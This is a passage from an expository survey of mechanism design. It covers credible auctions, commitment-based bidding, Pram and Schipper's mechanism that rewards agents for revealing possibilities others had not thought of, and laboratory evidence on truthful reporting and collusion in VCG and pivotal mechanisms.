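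The trilemma concerns sellers who want revenue, but the definition of credibility allows the auctioneer any objective. A planner who cares only about surplus can credibly run a second-price auction. When bidders are honest, the rules already give the item to the person who values it most, so no deviation can increase surplus, though inventing a bid that leaves the winner unchanged would not reduce it. This argument fails if the planner cares even slightly about revenue, because exaggerating the second-highest bid raises revenue without changing the winner. Akbarpour and Li note that their results need only small changes for an auctioneer who maximizes a weighted average of revenue and welfare.

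A planner who cares about the residents but not the town's budget isn't credible either. Such a planner would tell Ann that she owes nothing for the park, with the plausible excuse that it would have won without her. If Ann expects this, she can exaggerate her value for the park at no cost, as she could when the planner used no money.

The ascending auction also fails to solve the problem for a planner who has promised efficiency but secretly wants revenue, because it is credible only with the revenue-maximizing reserve price. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, and the item is worth nothing to the planner. An efficient auction has no reserve price, while the revenue-maximizing reserve price is 50 dollars. The planner can announce an auction without a reserve and then pretend that somebody is still bidding until the price reaches 50 dollars.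 This raises average revenue from about 33 dollars to about 42, but leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time.

Even the first-price auction's credibility depends on the bidders knowing enough about the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when the seller has private information about its own cost, the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction can be credible.

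### Making the bids verifiable

The simplest remedy is for bidders to announce their bids simultaneously and in public. Akbarpour and Li point out that the problem then disappears, since everyone can work out the price. The problem also shrinks if some bidders can later compare what they saw, because the seller then needs one explanation that fits all of it. Ann, Ben and Cara could check Ann's charge by comparing their bids. However, rival companies may not want to reveal what an oil field is worth to them, and an auctioneer may hide the winner's name to make collusion harder.

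Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, keep the bids secret until it is too late to invent a fake one. They use a *commitment scheme*, in which a bidder sends a coded version of its bid. The code reveals nothing about the amount, and the bidder can later open it only to the amount it originally chose. In the first round, every bidder sends in a coded bid and the auctioneer forwards all the codes to everyone. In the second round, the bidders open their codes and the auctioneer forwards the bids.

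A dishonest auctioneer can still submit fake bids in the first round, before it knows the real ones. Suppose it plants bids of 40, 49 and 60. Once Ann has opened her bid of 50, the auctioneer opens the 40 and the 49 and leaves the 60 closed, so Ann pays 49. The auction can't stop whenever a code stays closed, because anybody could then wreck it by sending a code and disappearing. In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, whoever fails to open a code pays a fine to the winner, so planting many high bids costs the auctioneer money.

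A large enough fine exists if the *hazard rate* of each bidder's value never falls as the value rises. The hazard rate at 50, for example, is how likely the value is to be right at 50, given that it is at least 50. Under this condition, the two-round auction is truthful, maximizes revenue and is credible, unless the auctioneer can break the code. For some distributions where very high values are more likely, no fine removes the temptation completely, and for others the auction can fail even with a single buyer.

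### Promising efficiency without a complete list

The planner can either announce a complete outcome function, which specifies the outcome at every profile of reports, or promise only that the outcome it chooses will have a certain property, such as efficiency.

If the town's residents report whole-dollar values from 0 to 100 for the park and the library, there are about a trillion possible profiles, and no planner would list an outcome for each. It would announce that it will build whichever has the larger total. As long as everyone knows that these are the only two options, this is almost the same as listing every outcome, because it leaves only ties unsettled.

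A planner that doesn't know in advance what the agents might report or what it might be able to build can make only one of the two promises. Pram and Schipper point out that it can't describe its outcome function to the agents beforehand. It can still promise to choose an outcome with the highest total value among all those that turn out to be possible. They argue that this promise is enough if the planner also commits to rules for calculating transfers from information that everyone will understand by the end. They use it to build a mechanism that gets agents to reveal possibilities the planner had not thought of.

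A planner who promises efficiency can still choose any of the tied outcomes, and with Groves transfers the choice doesn't change anyone's utility. If Ben values the library at 35, the two buildings tie at 60. With Clarke transfers, Ann and Cara each get a utility of 10, Ben gets 0 and the planner collects 40, whichever building the town chooses. If the town chooses the park, Ann pays the whole 40. If it chooses the library, Ben pays 35 and Cara pays 5.

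Omitting the transfers is more serious. Efficiency doesn't restrict them, so a planner who promised only efficiency could charge Ann 39 without breaking its word. Promising "a Groves transfer" would not help much, because the planner is free to choose h_i, and for any single set of reports some h_i produces a charge of 39. The planner has to announce the formula itself, as in Clarke's mechanism. It would also have to announce any welfare weights. If it promised to maximize a weighted sum without announcing the weights, it could justify the library afterwards by giving Ben extra weight. The unweighted sum avoids this problem because it has no weights to adjust.

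The planner could also manipulate the list of feasible outcomes. After reading the reports, it could claim that the ground is too soft for a park, which would make the library the efficient choice. Adding an option can change what people pay even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose the planner adds a swimming pool that is worth nothing to Ann, 22 to Ben and 26 to Cara. The park still wins, with a total value of 60 against 48 for the pool. But without Ann the town would now choose the pool, so her charge rises from 35 to 38. The planner therefore has to fix the list in advance or let something other than its discretion determine it. In Pram and Schipper's model, the reports determine which outcomes the planner may choose from.

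### What an outsider could check

Pram and Schipper suggest that a third party, such as a court, could enforce their mechanism afterwards. Efficiency is well suited to this because the definition applies separately at each profile. An auditor with the final reports and the list of feasible outcomes can add up the values and check whether the planner chose the largest total, without a theory of how likely the reports were. By contrast, an auditor could hardly tell from one decision whether a planner was maximizing expected revenue.

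With thousands of possible combinations of projects, the auditor may not be able to find the best one. But anyone can prove that the planner broke its promise by naming one feasible combination with a higher total.

An audit of one decision checks only that choice, not the rule the planner used to make it, so a planner who always builds parks would pass in this town. The residents are still protected as long as they expect an audit whatever they report.

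The auditor also works only from reports and can't tell whether the residents were honest. If the planner has altered or invented some of the reports, the totals will still add up. The residents could prevent this by signing their reports, keeping copies and giving them directly to the auditor.

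## Efficiency when nobody knows all the possibilities

So far the agents have lacked information only about possibilities they had thought of. Ann doesn't know whether the lot floods, but she has heard of floods and can ask how likely one is. An agent is *unaware* of a possibility if it has never thought of it. It then has no view on how likely the possibility is and no reason to ask.

Pram and Schipper illustrate the difference with a building site near a railway station. A contractor tells the town that the diggers may or may not find an unexploded Second World War bomb. This rules nothing out, so it gives the town no information. But if the town had never thought of bombs, it can now ask every contractor what finding one would cost. If the contractor adds that a find is likely and would delay the work by three days, the town gets information too.

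A buyer who knows what to ask about can learn from a seller's silence. If a seller could easily prove that a roof is sound and doesn't, the buyer can assume the worst, which gives sellers a reason to disclose. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, point to earlier work showing that this argument fails when the buyer may be unaware of the matter. For example, a town that has never thought of bombs doesn't notice that nobody has mentioned them, so it can't infer anything from the silence.

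In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, came across the Soviet mathematician Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on calculating the radar reflection of a surface. That work led to the F-117 stealth fighter. Lockheed beat Northrop to the contract for the first demonstrator, and neither company saw the other's design. Pram and Schipper ask whether the military should have shown each company the other's ideas. Northrop might then have built the aircraft for less, with some compensation for Lockheed.

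### Types that agents can elaborate

The standard model has no room for this, because its agents have beliefs about every possible type profile. Pram and Schipper therefore give each agent an *awareness level*, which is roughly the list of things it has thought of. In their main example, two suppliers could carry out a project whose cost depends on three items, a, b and c. Supplier 1 has thought of a and b, and supplier 2 has thought of b and c. Each supplier's type is a table of its costs:

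| Item | Supplier 1 at first | Supplier 1 with all items | Supplier 2 at first | Supplier 2 with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | 23 | – | 19 |
| b | 41 | 41 | 38 | 38 |
| c | – | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 64 | 80 | 67 | 86 |

A dash marks an item that the supplier hasn't thought of.

The totals of 64 and 67 cover different items, so comparing them doesn't show which supplier is cheaper. When supplier 1 hears of item c, it *elaborates* its type by adding its cost for c. The model assumes that agents can overlook things but are right about whatever they have thought of. It also assumes that they know their own cost for an item as soon as they hear of it, though Pram and Schipper acknowledge that finding out can take substantial effort.

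The *pooled awareness* of a group is the smallest level that contains everything any member has thought of. Here it is {a, b, c}, which is more than either supplier has thought of alone.

An outcome function is now utilitarian ex-post efficient if, for every awareness level ℓ and every profile t of types at that level,

Σ v_i(f0(t), t_i) ≥ Σ v_i(x0, t_i) for every x0 in X0(ℓ)

where X0(ℓ) contains the outcomes that are feasible as far as anyone at level ℓ can tell. Further awareness can enlarge this set, when somebody thinks of a new design, or shrink it, when somebody thinks of a reason why an old design can't work. The earlier extended abstract by Pram and Schipper allowed only the first.

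The condition covers every level because the planner can't know in advance which level the reports will reach. The planner aims to carry out the efficient outcome at the pooled level. Supplier 1 should get the job at a cost of 80. If item c cost supplier 1 25 instead of 16, its total would be 89 and supplier 2 should get the job. If there is a fourth item that nobody has thought of, the planner can meet the definition and still hire the wrong supplier.

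### Why bidders keep quiet

An ordinary auction doesn't pool the bidders' awareness. Pram and Schipper show this with two bidders for one object. Suppose the object is a field. Fay values it at 2 dollars and Gus at 1. Fay has thought of keeping bees there and Gus hasn't, but Gus would value the field at 3 if the idea came up.

In a second-price auction, both bid honestly based on what they have thought of. Fay wins with a bid of 2, pays 1 and gains 1. The field should go to Gus, who would bid 3 if Fay mentioned the bees. But he would then get the field for 2 and Fay would gain nothing, so she keeps quiet. Gus can't ask her about the bees because they haven't occurred to him.

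### Reporting in rounds

Pram and Schipper replace the single report with several rounds:

1. Each agent reports a type, which may leave out things it has thought of.
2. The planner combines everything mentioned in the reports into one list and publishes it.
3. Each agent reports again. The new report must cover the whole list and agree with the agent's earlier report, but it may also add things the agent had held back.
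4. The planner publishes the new list, and the rounds continue until every agent repeats its last report. The planner then chooses the outcome with the largest surplus according to the final reports.

The planner publishes the list of items but not the suppliers' costs. If it published the costs, a supplier could base its second report on the other supplier's first report, and honest reporting might no longer be its best strategy. The planner can also add any relevant item it has thought of to the list.

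In the example, the suppliers report totals of 64 and 67 in the first round. The planner publishes {a, b, c}, and they report 80 and 86 in the second. In the third they repeat these reports and the process stops. If agents are honest, three rounds are always enough, because the first reveals everything that anyone has thought of, the second adds the missing values and the third confirms them. If agents withhold information, the process may take longer, but it must end because the model has finitely many awareness levels.

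An agent can't choose all its reports in advance, because it can't yet imagine some of the situations it will face. Pram and Schipper therefore use *conditional dominant strategies*. At every round, as far as the agent can then foresee, honesty must be at least as good for it as anything else it could do from that point on, whatever the others do. As with ordinary dominance, the agent needs no beliefs about how likely the others' types are.

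### Paying the first to speak

Each agent's transfer has three parts:

x_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(f0(t), t_j) + h_i(t_−i) + a_i

Here t is the final profile of reports. The first two parts are a Groves transfer, except that h_i may also depend on the final awareness level. The third part, a_i, rewards awareness. If exactly one agent was the first to report everything on the final list, it receives m, and the other n − 1 agents each pay m/(n − 1). If several agents tied for first, or no agent had thought of the whole list, a_i is zero for everyone. The two suppliers receive nothing for items a and c because neither had thought of both.

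The payment has to cover the most that the agent could have gained by holding something back. For agent i and final level ℓ it is

m_i(ℓ) = max [m_i(ℓ') + U_i(ℓ') − U_i(ℓ)], or zero if this is negative

where the maximum runs over all lower levels ℓ' and all type profiles at the two levels. U_i(ℓ) is what agent i gets from the outcome and its Groves transfer when the rounds end at ℓ and everyone is honest. U_i(ℓ') is what it gets when they end at ℓ', valuing the outcome there by its true type at level ℓ. The formula includes m_i(ℓ') because an agent who mentions only some of what it has thought of may still collect the smaller payment for being first to reach ℓ'. At the lowest level, m_i is zero. The extended abstract left out the floor at zero, without which the payment could become a fine for speaking up.

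Suppose Fay's value is never above 2 and Gus's is never below 1. Fay could gain at most 2 − 1 = 1 by keeping quiet about the bees, and she might gain nothing from the auction if she mentions them, so she is offered 1 for mentioning them. She speaks up and receives as much as she would have gained by staying silent. Gus wins the field, which is worth 3 to him, and pays 2 to the planner and 1 to Fay.

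### Why speaking up is best

Once the list is fixed, so are the awareness payments. The rest of each agent's transfer is an ordinary Groves transfer, so agents do best by reporting their values honestly. It remains to show that no agent gains by leaving something off the list.

Suppose agent i is the only one to have thought of everything on the final list ℓ. If it reports everything, it gets U_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ). If it holds something back for good, leaving the list ℓ', it gets at most U_i(ℓ') + m_i(ℓ'). By the definition of m_i(ℓ), reporting everything gives it at least as much, whatever the types are. If another agent reports the same things in the same round, they go on the list anyway. Holding back would only make the other agent the sole first to report them, and agent i would have to pay a share of that agent's reward. An agent cannot hold back something already on the list.

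This comparison doesn't cover one kind of delay. Suppose Gus would report a value of 3 if he heard about the bees in the first round but only 1 if he heard in the second. Fay could then wait a round, still be the first to mention them, and also win the field. Honesty is the best strategy if the others' reports depend on what is on the list and not on when it was added.

### Why not pay for the gain to society

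Pram and Schipper show that paying people the amount by which their idea raises the surplus, which may seem more natural, fails to ensure that they share it. Suppose Fay values the field at 3, and Gus values it at 0 until he hears about the bees and at 2 afterwards. If Fay keeps quiet, she gets the field for free and gains 3. If she tells him about the bees, she still wins but pays 2. The surplus is 3 either way, so her bonus is zero and she ends up with 1.

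In that case her silence does no harm, because the field should go to her anyway. But she would also keep quiet if the bees raised Gus's value to 5. If she spoke up, she would lose the field, on which she would have gained 3, and her bonus would be only 5 − 3 = 2. Part of what she would lose is a low price, and a bonus based on the surplus doesn't make up for that, because a higher price moves money from Fay to the planner without changing the surplus.

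### Hidden but never invented

Hearing about the bees changes Gus's value, so one agent's report affects another's valuation even though values are private at any given awareness level. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that efficiency is generally impossible when values are interdependent. Pram and Schipper avoid this impossibility because agents can hide possibilities they have thought of but can't describe ones they have never conceived of.

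Suppose that only Cara has thought of noise from the park at night, and that Ann would value the park at 20 instead of 50 if it occurred to her. With h_i set to zero, Cara gets 60 if she keeps quiet and 55 if she speaks up, as she did with the flood survey. Any payment of 5 or more for mentioning the noise removes her reason to keep quiet. The planner can safely pay more than 5, since Cara couldn't claim the money if she had never thought of noise. With the survey, a payment of more than 5 for reporting a flood risk would tempt Cara to report one even if her survey showed a dry lot.

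This only helps with differences in what people have thought of. If Ann needed Cara's survey to work out her own value for the park, values would still be interdependent after everyone had heard of floods, and the mechanism would not be efficient in general.

The argument is related to work by Daniel Krähmer and Roland Strausz, who found that when agents can only understate their types, keeping them truthful doesn't limit which allocation rules a planner can carry out. The model takes as given what each agent has thought of, but in practice a large payment might lead people to spend time thinking up remote contingencies.

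### What it does to the budget

The awareness payments sum to zero, so they never add to a deficit. The budget can balance exactly under the same condition as for ordinary Groves transfers, applied at each awareness level. Clarke transfers produce no deficit at any level. To calculate Ann's Clarke transfer, the planner works out which option would be best for Ben and Cara together, given all the possibilities anyone has mentioned, including those Ann mentioned.

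This matters more here than in the ordinary model, because the planner can't foresee how large a subsidy might become, and agents who doubt that the planner would pay it may not report honestly. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies are not necessarily an excuse for cost overruns. Their conclusion covers only contingencies that at least one participant had thought of before the decision. If workers find a bomb that nobody had mentioned, the theorem doesn't rule out an overrun.

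The guarantee also depends on how the planner calculates the Clarke transfers. Another example resembles the stealth contract:

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 5 | 10 |
| Cost to supplier 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Cost to supplier 2 | 4 | 6 |

Only supplier 1 has thought of the new design. Without it, supplier 1 should build the old design, for a surplus of 2. Once the new design is known, supplier 2 should build it, for a surplus of 4, so supplier 1 loses the job by sharing its idea.

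If the planner pays each supplier by comparing the result with what would be possible without that supplier, supplier 2 receives 7 and the buyer pays 6, which leaves a deficit of 1. As with the contractor who builds the park, the strict Clarke transfer would avoid the deficit only by not paying the supplier for its work.

### Who would refuse to take part

If nobody values any outcome below zero, each agent expects at the start that it won't lose by taking part in the Clarke version, but it considers only the outcomes it can foresee. It can't imagine that others have thought of possibilities it hasn't, so it expects either to receive an awareness payment or to see none made. It may later have to pay one.

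Suppose Fay values the field at 3 and Gus at 1, and that hearing about the bees would raise Gus's value to 4. These are the only possible values. If Fay kept quiet, she would win at a price of 1 and gain 2, so the payment for speaking up is 2. She speaks up, and Gus wins at a price of 3 and also pays her 2, which leaves him with 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Before she spoke, he expected to get nothing and pay nothing.

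Pram and Schipper also end up with an agent whose payoff is −1, but their numbers don't fit their formula. In their example, the aware bidder's value falls from 3 to 1 when the contingency is revealed. They calculate the payment as if that value were still 3. With the true value of 1, the payment would be zero and nobody would make a loss.

An agent can even pay for an idea that doesn't benefit him. Suppose, in the case where Fay values the field at 3 and Gus's value rises from 0 to 2, that 3 is the highest value Fay could have and that Gus's value could have risen above 3. Fay then keeps the field, and Gus pays her 3 dollars to learn about bees, although he has no field to keep them on.

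An agent who suspects that others have thought of more possibilities may therefore refuse to join, even without knowing what those possibilities are. The suspicion could also weaken the incentive to speak, since an agent who expects others to add to the list can't count on being the first, without a tie, to report all of it. Pram and Schipper leave the case of agents with such suspicions to future work.

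### Payments set by the worst case

Because the planner doesn't know what an agent would lose by speaking up, it pays for the largest possible loss. In the example with two designs, supplier 1 would have earned a profit of 1 by keeping quiet. But each supplier's costs could be any whole number up to 10, and if supplier 1's cost were 0 and its rival were expensive, it could have earned 5. It therefore receives 5, which is more than the surplus of 4 that the new design creates. Supplier 2 and the buyer pay 2.50 each, which leaves supplier 2 with 4.50 for a job that costs it 6.

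The planner could save money by assuming a narrower range of costs, but suppliers whose costs fell outside the range might then keep quiet. So by the end the planner has to know which values are possible at each awareness level, even though it doesn't need a complete list of possibilities at the start.

Another problem is that, under the mechanism, the planner also pays for irrelevant remarks. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"*, give an example in which two bidders value an object at 1 and 2. The lower-value bidder adds to its report that there may or may not be life on Mars. Neither bidder cares, but the planner has to pay the lower-value bidder 1 for mentioning it, and the other bidder pays 2 in all instead of 1.

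They solve this by rewarding awareness only if it changes which outcomes are feasible or could change how much somebody values an outcome. The bidder then neither gains nor loses by mentioning Mars. The planner has to apply the test to the pooled list, because an idea that looks irrelevant to the person who has it may matter a great deal when combined with somebody else's.

### Buying a complicated project

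For procurement, Pram and Schipper propose a version of the reverse second-price auction, in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. After the rounds of reporting, the supplier with the lowest final cost wins the project, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest cost. In the example with items a, b and c, supplier 1 does the work at a cost of 80 dollars and receives 86, for a profit of 6. With strict Clarke transfers, it would have received nothing and the planner would have kept 80 dollars from the buyer.

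The buyer also pays the awareness reward, whether or not the supplier who earned it wins the project. The buyer pays no reward if it was the first to mention everything, or if no single supplier had thought of the whole list. Since the buyer makes every payment, the budget balances. No supplier loses money by taking part, because the losers pay nothing and the winner receives at least its cost, so even suppliers who suspect that others have thought of more have no reason to stay away.

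The buyer has no such protection. Suppose item c is the only thing anyone could overlook, only supplier 1 has thought of it, and either supplier's cost for a and b alone could be anywhere from 50 to 100 dollars. A supplier might then have made a profit of up to 50 by keeping quiet, so supplier 1 receives 50 on top of the price of 86. The buyer pays 136 for a project worth 100 to it. Supplier 1 didn't need the extra 50 as a reason to mention c, because without c supplier 2 would have won with a cost of 57 against supplier 1's 64.

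The rewards add up across items, so a supplier that had thought of three new items and could have revealed them one at a time would receive 150 if the range of costs were the same at each step. The auction awards the project even if its full cost turns out to be more than it is worth to the buyer, so the auction is efficient only if the buyer wants the project at that cost.

Economists have long argued that auctions suit standard goods better than complicated projects, because competitive bidding stifles the exchange of expertise between buyer and supplier while negotiation encourages it. This argument goes back to a 1977 article by Victor Goldberg. A 2003 study of US military purchasing also found that auctions work best for well-specified, off-the-shelf goods. But it found that the Navy had saved substantial sums by auctioning contracts for custom-made devices that keep ships at a safe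 distance from piers.

US legislators sided with the critics and in 2021 passed a law against reverse auctions for complex, specialized or substantial design and construction services above a certain contract value. A proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024), would implement the law. The agencies proposing it assumed that few construction contracts used such auctions. ASA (2024), a subcontractors' association, championed the ban, citing the complexity of federal construction. In September 2026 the responsible council proposed rewriting the parts of the regulation where the ban would go, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

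Pram and Schipper answer the complaint about lost expertise by pointing out that negotiation both divides a surplus, which an auction can also do, and uses what each side knows to work out what the surplus is. Buyers already ask for information and proposals before they invite bids. The mechanism makes this stage part of the auction and pays suppliers for what they contribute. The proposed ban defines a reverse auction as a real-time contest in which bidders can keep lowering their bids, so it may not cover this mechanism, where suppliers can't revise the costs they have already reported.

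Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt (2020) address part of the same problem by studying two suppliers who may have spotted flaws in a buyer's design. In their model, everyone knows what a repair costs, an industry expert confirms it, and the flaw doesn't affect the suppliers' own costs. In Pram and Schipper's model, each supplier works out for itself how a new item changes its costs, which is closer to a project where one firm can deal with a problem more cheaply than another.

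The engineering firms' association ACEC raises a different objection, that price should never be the main reason for choosing a supplier. The reverse auction doesn't meet this objection because its outcome depends only on costs. Pram and Schipper's general mechanism could, since a buyer can report a higher value for the same building when a better firm designs it.

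## How people behave in these mechanisms

The theorems about Groves transfers prove that participants can't gain by misreporting their values, but not that people will recognize this. Economists can test whether people do by running laboratory experiments in which they tell participants what each outcome is worth to them, pay them accordingly, and compare their reports with the assigned values.

### Reports on a public project

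Many of these tests use the *pivotal mechanism*, which applies Clarke transfers to a decision about whether to build a project. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rules to groups of five or ten people who each knew only their own value. Fewer than 10 percent of reports were truthful, and the false reports cost far more than they had expected. The experimenters concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

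Mori and Kawagoe (2001) found that 16 percent of reports were truthful when they explained only the rules, and 47 percent when they also gave participants tables of what each combination of reports would earn them. They argue that people find the dominant strategy hard to recognize because in any given situation some lie does just as well. Ben's harmless lies about the library do as well as the truth, so experience can't teach him that 30 is the right report.

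Some decisions give clearer feedback. If two people share the office thermostat and the planner pays Groves transfers, someone who overstates their preferred temperature by two degrees moves the thermostat by one degree and ends up 2 dollars worse off, whatever the other person reports. Any lie leaves the person who tells it worse off, so honesty is the only best reply to any report.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) study *secure* mechanisms, in which honesty is a dominant strategy and every *Nash equilibrium* also leads to the right outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The mechanism for the thermostat is secure, but the one for choosing between the park and the library is not. If Ben and Cara each report 60 for the library, the town builds it, and none of the three residents can gain by reporting differently. According to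 Saijo and colleagues, no rule that maximizes the surplus is secure when the choice is whether to build one indivisible project.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2003) compared a secure Groves mechanism with a pivotal mechanism that has many equilibria. Participants chose dominant strategies significantly more often in the secure one. Paul Healy (2006) also found that VCG did well when the outcome could vary continuously. Groups of five chose the level of a public good under five mechanisms, and VCG was the most efficient. The poor results with the pivotal mechanism may therefore be due more to yes-or-no decisions than to Groves transfers in general.

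### Good decisions without a gain

Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, kept the task as simple as they could. Pairs of students decided on a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other. Each chose a number from 0 to 20 using a payoff table, without being told the rules behind it. The pivotal mechanism built the project if the numbers added up to at least 20, split the cost equally and charged Clarke transfers. The study had 160 participants, 40 in each of four versions, and each played 20 rounds.

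When students saw only their own payoffs, those with the lower value chose a dominant strategy 85 percent of the time and those with the higher value 87 percent of the time. The pairs built the project in at least 371 of 400 cases. With a simpler mechanism, in which each student offered a contribution and got it back if the total fell short of the cost, they built it only 103 times.

The high rate of dominant strategies includes many reports that differed from the participant's exact value. With whole-number reports, a student with a value of 9 earns the same by reporting 8 or 9, whatever the other student does, so Homma and colleagues count both as dominant. Of the 400 reports by students with a value of 9, 213 were 8 and only 128 were 9.

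The difference matters to the other student, who values the project more. The project creates a gain of 2. If both report honestly, the other student is pivotal and pays a charge of 1, which leaves the pair with half the gain. If the first student reports 8, the charge rises to 2 and the pair keeps none of the gain. Either way, the first student ends up 1 worse off than without the project, because their value is 9 and their share of the cost is 10. So although the pivotal mechanism led to the right decision far more often than voluntary contributions did, the pairs' total earnings were not significantly different in 15 of the 20 rounds.

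Voluntary contributions did better when both students could see each other's payoffs. Pairs built the project 316 times under this condition and kept significantly more of the gain than under the pivotal mechanism, although the pivotal mechanism still led to the right decision in at least 370 cases. In the pivotal version, 70 of the lower-value students' 400 reports were 10, a report that costs them nothing and removes the other student's charge. The later journal version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* notes that such reports are consistent with a wish to increase the pair's total earnings. Some untruthful reports may therefore be deliberate kindness rather than confusion.

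### Bidding too much

In second-price auctions, people usually bid more than the item is worth to them. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that prices in sealed-bid second-price auctions were about 11 percent higher than honest bidding would produce. Kagel and Levin later found that in auctions with five bidders, only about 30 percent of bids equaled the bidder's value and more than 60 percent exceeded it. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) point out that dominant strategies remained the "gold standard" of the field for over forty years despite such evidence.

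Overbidding often doesn't reduce efficiency. If Ann, Ben and Cara all bid a tenth more than their values for the lot, Ann still wins and pays 33 dollars instead of 30. The lot goes to the wrong person only when somebody overbids by enough to beat the person who values it most. If only Ben overbids, bidding 55, he wins a lot worth 30 to him and pays 50. But most overbids don't lose the bidder money, so bidders have few chances to learn not to overbid.

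People bid much closer to their values in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Shengwu Li (2017) proposed that this is because staying in until the price reaches one's value is *obviously dominant*, while bidding one's value in the sealed-bid auction is dominant but not obviously so. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any other strategy from the first point where the two differ, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best.

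In the sealed-bid auction, Ben's worst outcome from honestly bidding 30 is gaining nothing, while his best outcome from bidding 60 is getting the lot for free and gaining 30. To see why 60 is a mistake, he has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. In the ascending auction, he only has to decide whether to stay in. At a price of 20, leaving gives him nothing, and staying until 30 can't leave him worse off. Once the price reaches 30, he can't gain by staying.

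Li tested the idea on auctions and on a procedure without money, in which people take turns choosing prizes. When participants had to rank all the prizes in advance, 36 percent of the games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with 7 percent when participants chose a prize on their turn.

Bidders do not always overbid. In *Multi-object auctions with package bidding* (Chen and Takeuchi, 2008), participants could bid on combinations of items, and most bid their true values or less. The sealed-bid Vickrey auction raised more revenue than an ascending version, but the ascending version gave bidders higher profits, was more efficient overall and reached full efficiency more often.

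Buyers and sellers who are used to shading their offers may keep doing so in these mechanisms. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people persistently shade their offers even when an extra payment makes honesty the dominant strategy.

### Telling people to be honest

A planner can tell people that honesty is their best strategy. *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms* tested this in a Vickrey auction for several units. The share of truthful bids was 20 percent without advice and 47 percent with it. Some participants may just have been obeying the experimenter, so the researchers also gave advice in an auction where winners pay their own bids and honesty is not the best strategy. Advice had a significantly smaller effect there, which suggests that many people in the Vickrey auction followed it because they understood the reason for it.

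Even so, about half the bids were not truthful. Mori and Kawagoe got a similar result with payoff tables. Both rates of truthful bidding are well below those that Homma and colleagues found in a two-person game where each player had one table.

Giving people more information about incentives can also make them less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review experiments on payment schemes that are supposed to make people state their beliefs honestly. They find that the incentives in the most popular schemes discourage honesty. They distinguish tests of behavior inside a mechanism from direct tests of how people respond to its incentives. A planner who wants to use a VCG mechanism would need both kinds, because people may report honestly only as long as they trust the advice and don't examine the payments.

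### Lying together

Dominant strategies protect against lies by one agent at a time. Suppose Ben and Cara agree that each will report 60 for the library and leave their reports for the park unchanged. The library then wins by 130 to 60. It would still win by 70 to 60 without Ben, and by 70 to 50 without Cara, so neither is pivotal and neither pays anything. The table shows what each resident gets, after Clarke transfers, if one or both of them carry out the plan:

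| | Both honest | Only Ben reports 60 | Only Cara reports 60 | Both report 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | −5 | 30 | 30 |
| Cara | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Paid to the planner | 35 | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| Building | Park | Library | Library | Library |

Each person's lie keeps the other from having to pay. If Ben is sure that Cara will report 60, he gets 30 whether he lies or not, so he gains nothing by either keeping or breaking the agreement. But if he reports honestly, Cara has to pay 10, so the plan depends on a little trust, which neighbors often have.

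Ann can't profitably defend herself. She could make the park win by reporting 200 for it, but she would pay 110 dollars for an option that she prefers by only 40 dollars.

Agreements among bidders are easier to keep in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions. In the sale of the lot, Ann could pay Ben to stay away, so that she pays Cara's bid of 15 instead of 30. Ben can't profit by breaking the deal, because Ann still bids 50 and he would have to pay that much to win. In a first-price auction, Ann would need to bid only slightly more than 15 to beat Cara, so Ben could break the deal and win by bidding 20.

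### Prices that are too low

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006), Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom discuss why sellers rarely use VCG to sell several items. Suppose the town divides its lot into two halves. Hana needs the whole lot and values it at 50 dollars. Ivo wants only the eastern half and Jen only the western half, and each values their half at 60 dollars.

If Jen doesn't take part, Ivo wins and pays 50 dollars. If she does, she and Ivo both win and pay nothing. Without Ivo, Jen's 60 would still beat Hana's 50, so Ivo's presence doesn't make the others worse off, and the same is true of Jen's. Jen's participation therefore cuts the town's revenue from 50 dollars to zero, even though Hana offered 50 dollars for the land.

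People who should lose can manipulate the same auction. If Ivo and Jen each valued their half at only 10, Hana should win, but Ivo and Jen could get the halves for free by each bidding 60. A single bidder who values the whole lot at 20 could do the same by registering under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. But sellers usually turn to package auctions because some bidders, like Hana, need several items together.

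Some governments have responded by charging winners enough that no group of losers has offered more. In the example, Ivo and Jen would have to pay at least 50 dollars between them, perhaps 25 each. This protects revenue, but honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. Under a common way of splitting the payment, Ivo would pay only 10 dollars if he claimed that his half was worth 20.

Low prices can embarrass a government even when the auction works as intended. New Zealand used second-price auctions to sell radio spectrum in 1990. The economist John McMillan reported that one company bid 100,000 New Zealand dollars and paid the second-highest bid, which was 6 dollars. The public could see both numbers, though the low price doesn't show that the spectrum went to the wrong company.

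### Revealing too much

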